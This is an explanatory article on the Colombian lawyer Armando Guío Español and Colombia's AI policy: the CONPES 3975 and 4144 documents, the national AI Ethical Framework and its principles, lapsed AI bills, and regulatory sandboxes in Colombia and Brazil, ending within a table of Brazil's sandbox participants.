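# Armando Guío Español on AI policy and ethics in Colombia and Latin America

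## Guío's career and Colombia's national AI policy

Armando Guío Español is a Colombian lawyer who advises governments, most of them Latin American, on artificial intelligence (AI). He earned a law degree at the Universidad de los Andes in Bogotá in 2014, a Master of Laws at Harvard in 2016 and a Master of Public Policy at Oxford in 2018, according to *Armando Guio-Espanol*, his biography on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Guío recalls in *How the OECD AI Policy Observatory has shaped Colombia* (2021) that he taught the history of Roman law at a local university before graduate study abroad turned him towards technology.

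Guío was a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society in 2018–19 and later an affiliate. He did much of his work for governments as a consultant to CAF, the Development Bank of Latin America and the Caribbean. He now directs the Global Network of Internet and Society Centers, a coalition of more than 100 academic institutions according to his newer Berkman Klein Center biography, and sits on expert groups of the International Telecommunication Union and UNICEF. The Baker Institute's *Armando Guio Español* also lists him as a nonresident scholar there and a member of an OECD expert group on AI and risk.

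None of these posts gives him authority over a ministry. Consultants draft and recommend, and officials decide what to adopt. Consultants' contributions to Colombia's national AI policy are hard to separate from officials' decisions because the official text names ministries and agencies but no consultants.

### What a CONPES document can compel

Colombia sets much of its national policy through numbered documents of the National Council for Economic and Social Policy (CONPES, from its Spanish initials), which includes the president and the cabinet. The National Planning Department drafts each document with the ministries concerned, but the document is not binding until the council approves it. The August 2024 draft of the Departamento Nacional de Planeación's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2024) states on its cover that nothing in it is final before the council's approval.

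Once approved, a CONPES document assigns specific tasks to specific public bodies, with start and end dates and a timetable for reporting. Because it is not a statute, it cannot create rights that citizens could enforce against companies or penalties for breaking a rule. The government has to go to Congress for those. A CONPES document also has limited force within the state. The 2019 policy ends with a list of requests to ministries, and the council made the ministries' targets subject to available funding.

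### The 2019 policy

The council approved CONPES 3975, the *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial*, on 8 November 2019, under President Iván Duque. According to its diagnosis, Colombia had fallen from 49th place in 2014 to 58th of 63 countries in 2019 in a world ranking of digital competitiveness. The country had endorsed the OECD's AI principles in May 2019 but had not yet begun to apply them.

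People often call this document Colombia's first AI strategy, but most of it concerns digital technology in general. The council set four specific objectives:

- to lower the barriers that keep firms and public bodies from adopting digital technology;
- to create conditions for digital innovation in both sectors;
- to train people for what the document calls the Fourth Industrial Revolution;
- to prepare the country for the economic and social changes that AI will bring.

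Fourteen lines of action follow from these, covering some subjects far from AI, such as electronic invoicing, telework and 5G spectrum. Most of the AI content is in the thirteenth line, which has twenty actions. The Labour Ministry had until December 2020 to study the effect of AI on jobs. The planning department was to report on regulation that might hold back an AI market. The Presidency was to help supervisory agencies set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised, time-limited tests of a technology.

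The first of the twenty is an order to write an ethical framework. The council assigned this to the Ministry of Information and Communications Technologies and the Presidency, to be done between January and November 2020. The framework had to follow the OECD principles, address at least justice, transparency, freedom, responsibility, inclusion and human rights, and include concrete mechanisms for putting each principle into practice. The council also required working groups with scientists and academics.

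The document also has fourteen "principles for the development of AI", which show its priorities better than its objectives do. Four have the word "market" in their titles. The first is that Colombia should become a laboratory for its own AI market. The third requires any regulation that affects AI to come with evidence that the state needs to intervene. The fourth calls for regulatory experiments and a risk-based approach. The sixth, on inclusion, presents the AI market as the means of reaching poor and rural Colombians, and the seventh covers both ethics and security. Others deal with access to data, credible commitments to investors, the role of universities, foreign talent, and the state as a large customer for AI. The council left all fourteen open to revision as the technology changed.

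The indicative budget was about 121.6 billion pesos for 2019 to 2022. The Education Ministry had the largest share, 55.4 billion, and the technology ministry had 40.2 billion. The table shows only dashes for Colciencias, then the state's science agency, although the council had asked it to open a permanent funding line for AI research by June 2020. The council attached no new money to this task, one of the more demanding AI tasks on the list, and may have expected the agency to use its ordinary budget.

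### What Guío did

The OECD biography states without qualification that Guío "designed Colombia's first AI Strategy". The approved text of CONPES 3975 neither confirms nor refutes this. Its title page credits the planning department, the technology ministry and the Presidency. Guío's name does not appear in the action plan, the recommendations or the bibliography, and the list of abbreviations includes the Inter-American Development Bank but not CAF. These omissions prove little, since documents of this kind credit institutions but seldom their advisers.

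Thoene, García Alonso and Dávila Benavides (2024) report in *Ethical Frameworks and Regulatory Governance* that CAF gave the government technical assistance from 2019 onwards and that Guío directed it, which would mean he was involved in the year the policy was drafted. Their article is not independent of his own account on this point, because the only person they interviewed about the making of the policy was Guío himself (they print his surname as "Guido").

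The evidence is firmer for the period after November 2019. The August 2020 discussion draft of the Ethical Framework, *Marco ético para la inteligencia artificial en Colombia* (Guío Español, 2020), names him on its title page as author and CAF consultant, and ties the work to CONPES 3975. In his July 2021 essay for the OECD, twenty months after the council's vote, he still writes "As I develop Colombia's national AI strategy".

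That present tense makes sense if "strategy" means the whole body of work that grew out of the 2019 document, rather than the document alone. Thoene and colleagues use the word this way, listing twelve texts that run from CONPES 3975 itself to a set of expert recommendations in July 2022. So Guío's part in carrying out the policy is well documented, while his part in writing CONPES 3975 is plausible, and the evidence for it is his biography and an interview with him.

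### The task force and the council

Two of the bodies in that later work were meant to give the government a permanent source of advice on AI. The 2019 action plan did not include an AI task force; the government added one in November 2020. In his 2021 essay, Guío describes it as a unit within government "to implement our strategy". According to Thoene and colleagues, it began with six people from different professions, led by an AI expert, and its job was to connect regulators with specialists.

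The council originated in the 2019 text, under which the Presidency was to arrange, by October 2020, an international council of experts inside Colombia's Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a partnership with the World Economic Forum. The resulting council seems to have been closer to the cabinet. Thoene and colleagues describe a council within the state that would propose policy, with six government members and nine international experts as permanent guests. An older Berkman Klein Center biography states that Guío, as a CAF consultant, led the design of Latin America's first governmental AI council, presumably this one. Designing the council was a smaller role than running it would have been. The article by Thoene and colleagues describes the council's membership and mandate but doesn't mention any proposals it produced.

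A third group is better documented. In October 2021, the government convened ten experts from Colombia and abroad to plan how to apply the policy, with a focus on education and employment. They finished on 19 July 2022, in the last weeks of Duque's term. Four of the academics in the group had ties to the Berkman Klein Center, whose network had trained Guío.

### Criticism of the first policy

Thoene and colleagues sort governments into four ideal types by how actively they control the dangers of AI and how actively they promote its development: the entrepreneurial state, the market-oriented state, the regulatory state, and the state that promotes self-regulation. They place Colombia in "a market-oriented state model that promotes self-regulation", which combines two of the four. The label fits well enough, since the policy contains four "market" principles and places a burden of proof on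 any new regulation.

Their second criticism, that the policy does not define actors, responsibilities or ways to monitor progress, is weaker because the text of CONPES 3975 contradicts it. Each action has a responsible body, a starting month and a finishing month, and the council scheduled seven half-yearly progress reports and a closing report for 30 June 2023. Those reports were to track whether agencies had carried out their actions and spent their budgets. The council also ordered some measurement of results. The technology ministry and the national statistics office were to run a survey in 2020 on the progress of digital transformation, and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution was to create and apply metrics for the impact of AI systems in the country by May 2021.

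Carolina Botero's complaint in El Espectador is harder to answer from the text of the policy because it concerns what the government did afterwards. According to Infojustice's summary of her column, she argues that the Duque government issued an ethical framework and a series of documents without evaluating their effects or gathering the views of local actors. She considers the lack of participation the more serious fault. Fundación Karisma, a Colombian civil-society organisation, has made a related demand that the state show, with evidence, how a given rule responds to national needs. The record on participation is mixed. Guío offered his 2020 draft as a contribution to a national conversation, and the council had asked for working groups with academics, but neither fact shows how much local views changed the policy.

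Guío's July 2021 essay came before both criticisms, but it is relevant to the question of follow-up. He reports that the Presidency, the ministries and the planning department had begun to meet periodically to discuss the initiatives they reported to the OECD, when even one such meeting had previously been hard to arrange. If his account is right, coordination improved, but that does not answer Botero's question about effects on the public. Guío returned to the strategy and its reception in a September 2025 essay for the Harvard magazine ReVista, as part of a wider argument about Latin American leadership.

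### The 2025 policy

Botero also faulted Duque's successor, Gustavo Petro, for making no progress and apparently wanting to start over. The OECD's list of *AI initiatives from Colombia* does include two plans from Petro's government, a National Digital Strategy for 2023–2026 with an AI component and a 2024 roadmap for AI. On 14 February 2025, his government published CONPES 4144, the first national policy devoted to AI alone.

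In its opening summary, CONPES (2025) acknowledged progress since the 2019 policy. It also conceded that Colombia was still weak in research, infrastructure, governance, talent and access to data (Digital Watch, *Colombia's national AI policy*). This is a sober official assessment of five years under a policy meant to prepare the country for AI, but it does not separate the effects of poor design from those of poor execution or lack of money.

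CONPES 4144 has six objectives: ethics and governance, data and infrastructure, research and innovation, skills, risk reduction, and AI adoption by public bodies, firms and regions. Ministries are to carry out 106 actions by 2030 at a cost of about 479 billion pesos, or US$126 million according to BNamericas' *Colombia releases AI policy to boost 'ethical' use of the technology*. That is roughly four times the budget of CONPES 3975 in nominal pesos and, unlike that budget, it is all for AI. The plan includes an update of the 2021 Ethical Framework and a "governance model" that two ministries are to design and the government is to establish by decree or a similar instrument.

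The government also consulted more widely, or at least documented its consultations better. More than 150 representatives took part, and the August 2024 draft drew over 1,000 comments and proposals. None of Guío's institutional biographies mentions a role for him in this second policy. As far as can be traced, he influenced it indirectly, through the framework that officials now have to update.

### Bills without a law

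Parts of CONPES 4144 need legislation, as BNamericas noted when the policy came out, and Congress has not supplied it. A first general bill, number 442 of 2025, took its inspiration from the European Union's AI Act and lapsed in mid-2025. The Science Ministry then filed Bill 043 of 2025, which merged more than thirteen initiatives. Revista Raya's *¿Por qué el Congreso de Colombia se niega a regular los usos* compares its scheme to a traffic light:

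- **Prohibited, with narrow exceptions:** systems that manipulate people without their knowledge, social scoring of citizens, and live facial recognition in public places, which only a judge could authorise in urgent cases.
- **Allowed under strict supervision:** high-risk systems, such as those for hiring, state subsidies, criminal investigation or predicting reoffending.
- **Allowed with light duties:** everything else, such as customer-service chatbots, where the main duty was to tell people that they were dealing with AI.

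A new authority under the Science Ministry would have enforced the rules. Petro sent Congress a message of urgency in September 2025 to speed up the bill, but Congress never voted on it. The bill lapsed on 19 June 2026 because Colombian law requires Congress to archive any bill that has not completed its passage within two legislatures.

The technology industry had wanted that outcome. Lozano (2026), in *¿Pagará Colombia el precio de no tener una Ley*, reports that the industry's trade association asked Congress to archive the bill, arguing that 91.8% of Colombian companies are small or medium-sized and only 2.4% of those use AI. The figures support a case for sparing small firms but are much less relevant to the state, which was already a heavy user of AI. Correcha Ángel and Morales Rueda (2026), in *Regulación adaptativa de la inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, put the number of AI systems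 in the national government at more than 94 in 2025. They also objected to that year's bills, but for including too little on meaningful human oversight, the right to contest an automated decision, independent audits and incident reporting.

Congress has since started again with new bills. Adolfo Gómez, a lawyer at the firm Garrigues, said in Semana's *Más controles o más innovación* (2026) that Bill 025 of 2026 largely repeats the archived text, with some changes to its principles on local knowledge and free competition. Lozano reported at least three general bills under way in Revista Raya in September, but mentioned two in an October article: one filed in the House in July and one from Senator John Amaya Rodríguez. Both were still in progress, and each has to pass every debate from the beginning.

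Their prospects depend partly on President Abelardo de la Espriella, who took office in August 2026. Lorenzo Villegas-Carrasquilla, another lawyer Semana consulted, expected the new government not to back the refiled bill as it stood, because such rules could hurt the sector. The president's own announcements are in line with this forecast. In September he promised to make AI a "state policy" and named David Vélez, the founder of the digital bank Nubank, as his unpaid chief adviser on it. Radio Santa Fe's *De La Espriella proyecta convertir a Colombia en el primer país* (2026) lists the aims as a smaller and cheaper state, better-targeted social programmes and an education system that prepares the young for AI. Vélez and his team are to present a project, but the announcement, as the station reported it, did not mention CONPES 4144, so it is unclear whether the project will build on the 106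 actions or replace them.

In 2019, CONPES 3975 set a deadline of September 2020 for Colombia Compra Eficiente, the state purchasing agency, to open public purchasing to new technologies. The agency's *Diagnóstico sobre la Contratación Pública de Soluciones Tecnológicas que incorporan Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), a July study of how public bodies buy AI, cites CONPES 4144 in its first lines. Under the new government, the agency has drafted a guide for bringing AI into state contracting itself, according to El Espectador's *Gobierno busca integrar la IA a la contratación estatal* (2026) of 27 November.

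## Colombia's Ethical Framework for AI

Guío's part in the Ethical Framework is easier to trace than his part in CONPES 3975, the policy that called for the framework. CAF's directorate for digital innovation of the state commissioned his discussion draft of August 2020 for the Presidency's office for economic affairs and digital transformation. In the acknowledgements, Guío states that the text does not represent the official opinions of the government or CAF. The framework remained a consultant's proposal until the Presidency published its own version in 2021.

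### Ethics before regulation

Guío begins his case for a framework with problems elsewhere in the region. In the Argentine province of Salta, officials and non-governmental organisations collected data on 200,000 people in vulnerable communities. With Microsoft's support, the province used machine learning to predict teenage pregnancy and school dropout. Activists objected that the project violated privacy and did not address the causes. Uruguay's government bought PredPol, a program for predicting crime, and replaced it within three years with statistical tools built by interior ministry staff.

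Guío argues for establishing ethical principles for AI before passing a law. He reasons that a public discussion of ethics can produce agreement on limits and disrupts innovation less than regulation does. It leaves people free to explore the technology, and their experience gives a government the evidence it needs to justify binding rules later. He expects the principles to become the basis of future regulation, and he advises the government to keep reviewing whether they need a legal instrument.

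The weakness is that non-binding principles don't require anyone to report what went wrong, so a government could wait for years and still have little evidence on which to base legislation. Guío recognized part of this problem and recommended metrics for the framework's effect on AI adoption and for cases in which AI harmed citizens or their fundamental rights, but he did not say who should collect them.

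He thought there was already enough evidence to restrict facial recognition. Following the AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, he calls for suspending all use of it in sensitive social and public settings, because the harm is irreversible. He also wants legislators to require transparency and give affected communities the power to refuse the technology. This is much more restrictive than letting innovators explore, and is close to the ban on live facial recognition in Bill 043 of 2025.

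Ulrich Astaiza (2023), in *La necesidad de un marco ético y legal obligatorio para la inteligencia artificial*, argues against waiting. He considers the framework advanced for its time but too weak on compliance. He wants Congress to enact a code of AI ethics with sanctions, like the disciplinary code that can end a Colombian lawyer's career. Without one, he argues, tools that monitor and profile people can circulate without consequences. He overstates the gap when he writes of a total absence of rules, since he also says that the Constitution already binds programmers like everyone else. But he is right that the framework gives an injured person no new legal claim.

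### The ten principles

Guío did not try to invent principles from nothing. He started from a Berkman Klein Center survey of AI principles around the world, and advised the government to select those that met Colombian needs and give them local content. He proposed ten:

1. Transparency: complete information on a system's design, operation and impact, short of business secrets.
2. Explanation: information that developers, users and affected people can understand.
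3. Privacy: no profiling and no use of private information without the person's authorisation.
4. Human control of a system's decisions.
5. Security: no harm to people's physical or mental health.
6. Responsibility for a system's results and any damage it causes.
7. Non-discrimination: no results that limit the rights of historically marginalised groups.
8. Inclusion: active participation of those groups in design, use and evaluation.
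9. Priority for the rights of children and adolescents.
10. Social benefit: a clear and identifiable gain for society.

Guío applies each principle to data, algorithms and practices, the three areas into which the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo divide data ethics. Transparency about data, for example, requires an organisation to disclose its sources and purposes. Transparency about algorithms requires it to publish the criteria behind a system's results, along with the system's accuracy and its false positives and negatives. Transparency about practices requires it to identify the people who built the system, their aims and their code of conduct. This method turns an abstract principle into several duties that different people can carry out, but it also allows contradictions, because Guío sometimes asks for incompatible things under the same principle.

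### Control, liability and social benefit

Human control comes in two phases. In the first, people keep full control, with the system advising and a person making each decision (human-in-the-loop). In the second, once the technology is more mature in Colombia, systems may decide more on their own while people supervise and can intervene (human-over-the-loop). Guío wants the transition to take account of social effects, especially on jobs. But he doesn't say how to measure maturity or who should judge it, so an agency eager to automate could declare the first phase over.

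Two of his other principles, security and non-discrimination, limit that risk. The first reserves for humans any decision that endangers a person's life or integrity, and the second reserves any decision that restricts the rights of marginalised groups. Neither reservation has an end date. He also says that automated systems should not converse with citizens without human control, and that a person must be able to step in at any moment. Read literally, this would rule out a chatbot that answers citizens at night with no official on duty.

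The default rule on responsibility is joint liability: designers, developers and the organisations that deploy a system all answer for the damage it does, unless someone shows that only one of them is at fault. If an agency buys a program to screen benefit claims, and a design flaw leads it to reject valid ones, a rejected claimant could pursue the vendor or the agency under this rule. Under the ethics of algorithms, though, Guío writes that once a system is in use, its results and their impact are the responsibility of whoever uses it to make decisions. The vendor could cite that passage to escape liability, but under the ethics of data Guío says that responsibility can never fall on a single actor.

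Holding designers liable for design defects and deployers for decisions about use could reconcile the first two passages, but it would divide liability by fault, and joint liability is meant to spare the victim from having to work out who was at fault. Since the framework is not law, a Colombian judge would in any case apply the ordinary rules on damages.

Under the principle of social benefit, Guío says that public bodies should not use systems that lack a clear social benefit, and that the state should discourage them elsewhere. An agency that applied only his general definition would rarely have to refuse a system, because he counts cost reduction and higher productivity as social benefits. Almost any commercial system is meant to achieve one or the other, and a program that saves money by turning away people who qualify for help would also meet the definition. His reading of the principle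 for algorithms is stricter, because it requires proof that the expected results serve a socially recognised end.

### The tools

Guío warns that the principles would never take effect in Colombian society without tools to implement them. He describes fifteen such tools, most of them borrowed from foreign governments, researchers and companies. He says that none guarantees success and that each organisation may choose those that suit it.

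The idea of algorithm assessment comes from New Zealand, whose government reviewed its own algorithms in 2018 and found that most agencies had no formal process for checking them during development and operation. Guío suggests that Colombia produce similar reports so that the state can keep track of its AI projects. Audits go further by testing how a system behaves, for instance with a controlled experiment that measures gender discrimination. Until then, academics and journalists had done most of these audits, often in breach of the companies' terms of service, and Guío cites a call for more systematic and legal methods.

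His principle requires information that people can understand, but his tool for explanation, which he calls "intelligent explanation", requires it only where the benefits exceed the costs. He borrows two examples from the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez and the lawyer Mason Kortz. Forcing a smart toaster to explain why the bread is done would be a waste, but society may accept a less accurate credit system if people can check that it does not discriminate. This is sensible up to a point, but the organisation that would pay for the explanation is also likely to be the one weighing the costs and benefits.

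Guío recommends ranking possible harm to a person by probability and severity, using a risk matrix from Singapore's model framework. He also asks for extensive simulation before deployment, continuous monitoring afterwards, and built-in ways for people to override a system or switch it off. Other tools fit the public sector less well. The data-cleaning steps, for example, come from the blog of the company Geotab, and the last is presented as a way to improve customer segmentation.

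### What an F1 score can hide

Guío withdraws the freedom of choice for two measures. He writes that confusion matrices and F1 scores must come before any deployment of AI in the country. A confusion matrix counts a system's correct and incorrect answers by type. Suppose a ministry uses a system to find out which of 1,000 applicants qualify for a subsidy, and 100 of them do:

| | Flagged as eligible | Not flagged |
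|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 80 | 20 |
| Not eligible | 40 | 860 |

The system is right about 940 people, so its accuracy is 94%, but a system that rejected everybody would still be 90% accurate. Precision is the share of flagged applicants who are eligible, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of eligible applicants the system finds, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73. A system that rejected everybody would have an F1 score of zero because it would find no eligible applicants, so Guío had good reason to ask for more than accuracy.

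Suppose that 30 of the 100 eligible applicants live in rural areas, and that they include 15 of the 20 people the system missed. Recall is then 50% for rural applicants and 93% for the rest (65 of 70), while the overall F1 score is still 0.73. The ministry would need a separate matrix for each group to see the difference. Under the principle of non-discrimination, Guío asks for constant monitoring of errors by sex, race, religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but he does not list place of residence or make the breakdown part of the compulsory test.

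Guío also sets no minimum score. F1 gives both kinds of error equal weight, although wrongly flagging an applicant costs the ministry money, while missing one may cost a family its income. He mentions that developers can give more serious errors more weight, but does not require it.

### The passage on general AI

Both measures suit systems that sort cases into categories, the kind Guío had in mind. He wrote in 2020 that the available AI was limited to specific tasks, and he thought debates about living alongside conscious machines were based more on fiction than on reality. He considered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most kinds of intellectual work, an exhausting subject that could distract from the data processing and algorithms already affecting thousands of people.

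This was a defensible choice of priorities, since Salta and Uruguay both ran into trouble without general AI. But the technical premise no longer holds. A single general-purpose model can now write software, converse with citizens and prove long-open mathematical theorems, and an agency can put it to uses that nobody has tested. Guío also conflated generality with consciousness, though a system can do many kinds of work and harm without being conscious. It is unclear whether he has changed his mind. According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Against the Odds* (2025), his September 2025 essay considers what a "more aggressive and adaptive AI agenda" for the region might look like, but the Center's summary does not mention general AI.

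### From the draft to the 2021 version

Sources differ on when the public consultation on the draft took place. LATINNO's *Ethical Framework for the Development of Artificial Intelligence* describes an open online consultation from early 2020 to August 2020, the month Guío's draft is dated. But in December, the Berkman Klein Center's *BKC Policy Practice on AI Hosts Expert Review of Colombia's AI Ethical Framework* (2020) described a consultation that President Duque had recently launched. There may have been two rounds.

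The Center held an expert roundtable on young people in late November 2020, with more than 25 participants from around the world. Guío opened it by presenting the government's aims, and a few participants then gave short talks on subjects such as young people's privacy and their part in designing technology. His ninth principle allows minors' data to be used only for activities in their best interests. It also calls for algorithms that children can understand and ways to involve them in evaluation.

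The Berkman Klein Center's *Summary Report of Expert Roundtable on Colombia's Draft AI Ethical Framework* (2021) sorts the participants' advice into four areas: adapting the principle to different contexts, balancing young people's protection with provision and empowerment, arranging a dialogue with many groups about implementation, and supporting the principle with law and policy. The advice about balance applies directly to the data rule, because an agency that read the rule cautiously might leave young people out of the data for services meant to help them.

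This advice was informed, but it came from Guío's own circle. As a fellow, he had worked with the Berkman Klein Center's Youth and Media team, and the Center credits that experience with shaping the draft's focus on youth. Colombian groups gave their views in separate discussion tables, described in *The Colombian case* (Muñoz, Tamayo and Guio, 2021). Companies could explain where a tool might hinder innovation, and universities asked for ethics in AI courses. The study reports that the government worked each table's conclusions into the framework, but it does not list the changes, so it only partly answers Carolina Botero's complaint about participation.

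Guío Español wrote the 2021 version with Elena Tamayo Uribe, Pablo Gómez Ayerbe and María Paula Mujica. A comparison with the draft, using the counts that Muñoz and colleagues give for the later text, shows a smaller document in several respects:

| | Discussion draft (2020) | Presidency's version (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | Guío | Guío and three co-authors |
| Intended users | Public and private sectors | National public sector |
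| Status | Consultant's proposal | Official guide, not mandatory |
| Principles | Ten | Nine |
| Tools | Fifteen | Eight |

The list of principles is one shorter only because it merges transparency and explanation. The tools changed more. Muñoz and colleagues describe eight, including a new public register of algorithms but not audits. The design of reliable systems, the section where Guío had placed the compulsory F1 score, seems to have become a recommendation, though the guide could hardly have made the score compulsory anyway because the guide itself is not mandatory.

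The largest change was dropping the private sector, because the 2019 policy and the draft had both aimed at companies as well as the state. Muñoz and colleagues suggest that if the state uses such a guide, firms could find it more credible. They propose that companies test the framework in a controlled setting so the government can use the results to write a private-sector version.

### Use by public bodies

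Guío and Tamayo had co-written the framework and Muñoz had reviewed the draft, so all three authors had an interest in its success, which makes their admissions more telling. They conclude that Colombia still needs to deepen practical implementation, and that some of the framework's principles are not "actionable", meaning that no method turns them into concrete steps. They cite research that found no evidence that a code of ethics influences software developers' decisions. They also urge the government to take "sturdier action" in regulating AI, a year after Guío had argued for putting ethics first.

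The authors put most hope in the register of algorithms, modelled on those of Amsterdam and Helsinki. For each project, a public body was to describe its use of AI, the ethical risks and how it was addressing them, its safeguards against discrimination, and a contact for questions. There were no sanctions, and the authors expected agencies to compete for a good reputation and citizens to monitor them. They write in one place that public bodies must report their systems and in another that the framework encourages them to, and they do not say how many had done so.

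The projects that Muñoz and colleagues name are evidence that the state was using AI, but not that it was using the framework. Agrosavia, the agricultural research corporation, analysed soil data from farmers and sent back advice on fertiliser. The national institute in charge of child adoption used AI in its interviews with applicant families. Muñoz and colleagues describe using the register to evaluate the ethics of such projects as an opportunity, which suggests that much of this evaluation had yet to happen.

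Other institutions took up the framework or its themes. The Inter-American Development Bank's *fAIr LAC Colombia* lists support for implementing the framework as the first objective of the bank's Colombian AI programme. The OECD lists a dashboard for putting the ethical principles into practice. Presidential Directive 03 of 2021, which had more force within the executive, requires national bodies to document decisions, manage risks and ensure transparency in their AI projects, according to a summary by the Universidad de los Andes. These are signs of official support, but none shows that an agency changed, delayed or abandoned a system because of the framework. By 2025, CONPES still rated the country's capacity for the ethical adoption and use of AI as low.

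Colombia's Presidency has since issued a separate guide for public entities, *Uso responsable de la IA*. It credits a team from the Presidency under Saúl Kattan Cohen, the senior adviser on digital transformation. The team does not include Guío. *Use of artificial intelligence in the Colombian public sector* (2026), a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure, lists six principles: human-centredness, transparency and accountability, equity, data protection, technical security, and sustainability.

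The recommended mechanisms include impact assessments, human supervision and training for officials, and Guío's draft contained similar measures. Sustainability has been added as a principle. Children's rights, the part of the draft that had drawn the most international attention, are no longer a separate principle.

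## Regulatory sandboxes in Colombia and Brazil

CONPES 3975 called for regulatory sandboxes, which let a regulator watch a new product in use and find out whether its own rules still make sense. The name comes from computing, where programmers run suspicious code in an isolated space so it cannot damage anything else. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority adapted the idea for financial companies, and regulators in many countries copied it. In 2020, Guío wrote a conceptual model for using sandboxes with AI in Colombia. He then drafted a discussion paper for CAF, *Sandbox Regulatorio de Inteligencia Artificial en Chile* (2021), and worked on two sandboxes in Brazil.

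### How a sandbox runs

The OECD's *Regulatory Sandbox Toolkit* (2025) divides the work into planning, execution, and closing and learning. Guío gives an imaginary example in a paper for the United Nations' Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC), *Regulatory sandboxes in developing economies* (2024), which also appeared in Spanish as *Entornos regulatorios de prueba en economías en desarrollo* (2025). A national health authority wants to use generative AI for diagnosis, but a rule requires patients' consent for any use of their data, even anonymised results. Together with the practice of Malaysia's central bank, one of his real cases, the example shows the usual sequence:

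1. The authority picks a rule to test. Here it is the consent rule, which had drawn complaints in a public consultation and which the authority has the power to change.
2. It selects participants by criteria set in advance. Guío's authority accepts local companies with at most 20 employees, and takes only two because it has two officials to supervise them.
3. The authority and each company agree on the limits of the test, the safeguards, the measures of success and any relief from the rules. The health authority could, for example, waive consent for anonymised results and keep every other duty in force.
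4. The company tests its product under real conditions, for up to 12 months in Malaysia, and sends the authority regular progress reports.
5. The company leaves the sandbox. In Malaysia, it then expands the service or withdraws it with as little disruption to customers as possible. Kenya's capital markets authority does not promise participants permission to operate afterwards.
6. The authority publishes what it learned and decides whether to change the rule for everyone.

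Guío calls a sandbox regulatory only if the authority experiments with its rules, or at least with how it interprets them. If officials only watch a company try out a product, he calls it a technology sandbox. If they only give legal advice, he compares it to an innovation space with a regulator as a guest. Other definitions, including the European Commission's, are looser. He found that several sandboxes in low- and middle-income countries did not meet his own definition.

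### Guío's case for small regulators

Guío interviewed officials responsible for six sandboxes in five countries and collected more than 60 documents. Three of the sandboxes were financial, in Colombia, Kenya and Malaysia. Two were AI sandboxes that data protection authorities in Colombia and Brazil ran or planned. The sixth, in Bermuda, was for renewable energy and was built around a Swedish company's plan for a wave power park.

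Guío argues that a sandbox gives officials access to technology they would otherwise rarely see, and evidence they can use for writing rules. A sandbox doesn't need a large department. The unit at Colombia's financial authority has no more than four or five people, who also do other work, and he thinks this helps because they stay in touch with the rest of the agency. The authority later promoted new rules on open banking and financial inclusion, while Malaysia's central bank obtained legal changes that widened its powers.

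But he does not recommend a sandbox to every regulator. His readiness test, the Regulatory Sandbox Maturity Assessment (RESMA), has five conditions. An agency first needs a public policy that supports experiments and a clear question about a rule. Without both, it should start with something simpler, such as an innovation hub where officials meet companies and learn about their products. The other conditions are enough money and staff, a working method that includes a way to record results, and some ability to influence policy, although he accepts that this influence may be gradual.

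These are sensible conditions, but RESMA has no scores or thresholds, so two officials could judge the same agency differently. The evidence behind it is also limited. Guío relied heavily on people who had run the sandboxes and had reason to speak well of them, and CAF, his frequent employer, had supported two of the six. He acknowledges that there is not yet enough data to understand the effects of sandboxes in these countries, and he leaves open whether they justify their cost.

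### Colombia's privacy sandbox

Colombia ran an AI sandbox, but it was narrower than the one Guío had proposed. In his 2020 model, he argued that no single discipline or supervisory authority could properly analyse a technology that affects the whole economy. He wanted one sandbox to serve several sectors and agencies, and expected its lessons to become a basis for common AI rules.

The Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, which enforces Colombia's data protection law, opened its sandbox plan for comment in November 2020 and received 77 comments from 17 contributors. It set out the final terms in *Sandbox on privacy by design and by default in Artificial Intelligence projects* (2021). The document quotes Guío's argument and allows other bodies to join as participants or observers. But the sandbox admits only e-commerce, advertising or marketing projects that are at the design stage and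 have not processed any personal data.

Selected companies were to receive at least a year of free, non-binding advice starting in July 2021, on matters such as assessing a project's privacy risks. They had to obey data protection law throughout. Because the Superintendence did not relax any rules or accept working products, it could learn how companies planned to comply but not how a rule affected a system in use. By Guío's later definition, the program was closer to legal advice than to a regulatory experiment.

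Guío's account of the results is the most detailed available, and it is discouraging. The Superintendence had planned a single call for applications but held two to attract more companies, and the first participants took two years to produce initial results. Guío does not name them or say how many there were. He reports that the authority started without any means of collecting information, so only the people directly involved learned anything. The authority had meant to draft guidelines from the results, but he mentions no guidelines. He still credits the sandbox with influencing the region and strengthening the authority's skills, though he gives no measure of either.

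He blames the choice of question as well as the missing records. Privacy by design, the practice of building data protection into a product from the start, was not urgent for Colombian regulators, and nobody had properly linked the sandbox to a planned reform. Lawyers led the team, so discussion centred on the applicable rules and neglected the technology.

### Brazil's sandbox on AI and data protection

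Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, studied other countries and met more than eight foreign counterparts before it began its sandbox project. Guío reports that this preparation helped persuade CAF to support the project. The two institutions reached an agreement in May 2023, and the ANPD opened a public consultation on 2 October. The consultation document, *Sandbox Regulatório de Inteligência Artificial e Proteção de Dados no Brasil* (Guedes, Moraes and colleagues, 2023), lists five authors from the ANPD and four from CAF, including Guío as a consultant. It credits CAF's methods and experience.

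The authors intended the sandbox to help the ANPD monitor how AI systems used personal data, gather evidence for future rules, and strengthen its claim to become Brazil's central AI regulator. The third aim gave the ANPD a stake in the project's success. A Brazilian law on start-ups allows regulators to suspend some rules during an experiment, but Guedes and colleagues noted that a sandbox does not always require suspending rules.

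The original legal question concerned Article 20 of Brazil's data protection law, which protects people from automated decisions that could affect their lives. The ANPD wanted to know how generative AI would affect how the article is applied, particularly how far such a system's results could be explained. In his ECLAC paper, Guío listed the project as still at the design stage and planned to last 12 to 18 months.

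After a call for participants in 2025, the ANPD selected three companies. The ANPD's *1º Relatório Parcial de Monitoramento* describes their products and the plans for testing them:

| Company | Product | Plan for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Prevvine | Medical assistant based on language models | Health professionals question it and judge its answers |
| Synapse AI | System for managing the flow of rail passengers | Researchers examine its algorithms, pseudonymisation and database security |
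| Metatext | Security tool for generative AI and AI agents | Researchers check its transparency and whether bank customers' data stay anonymous |

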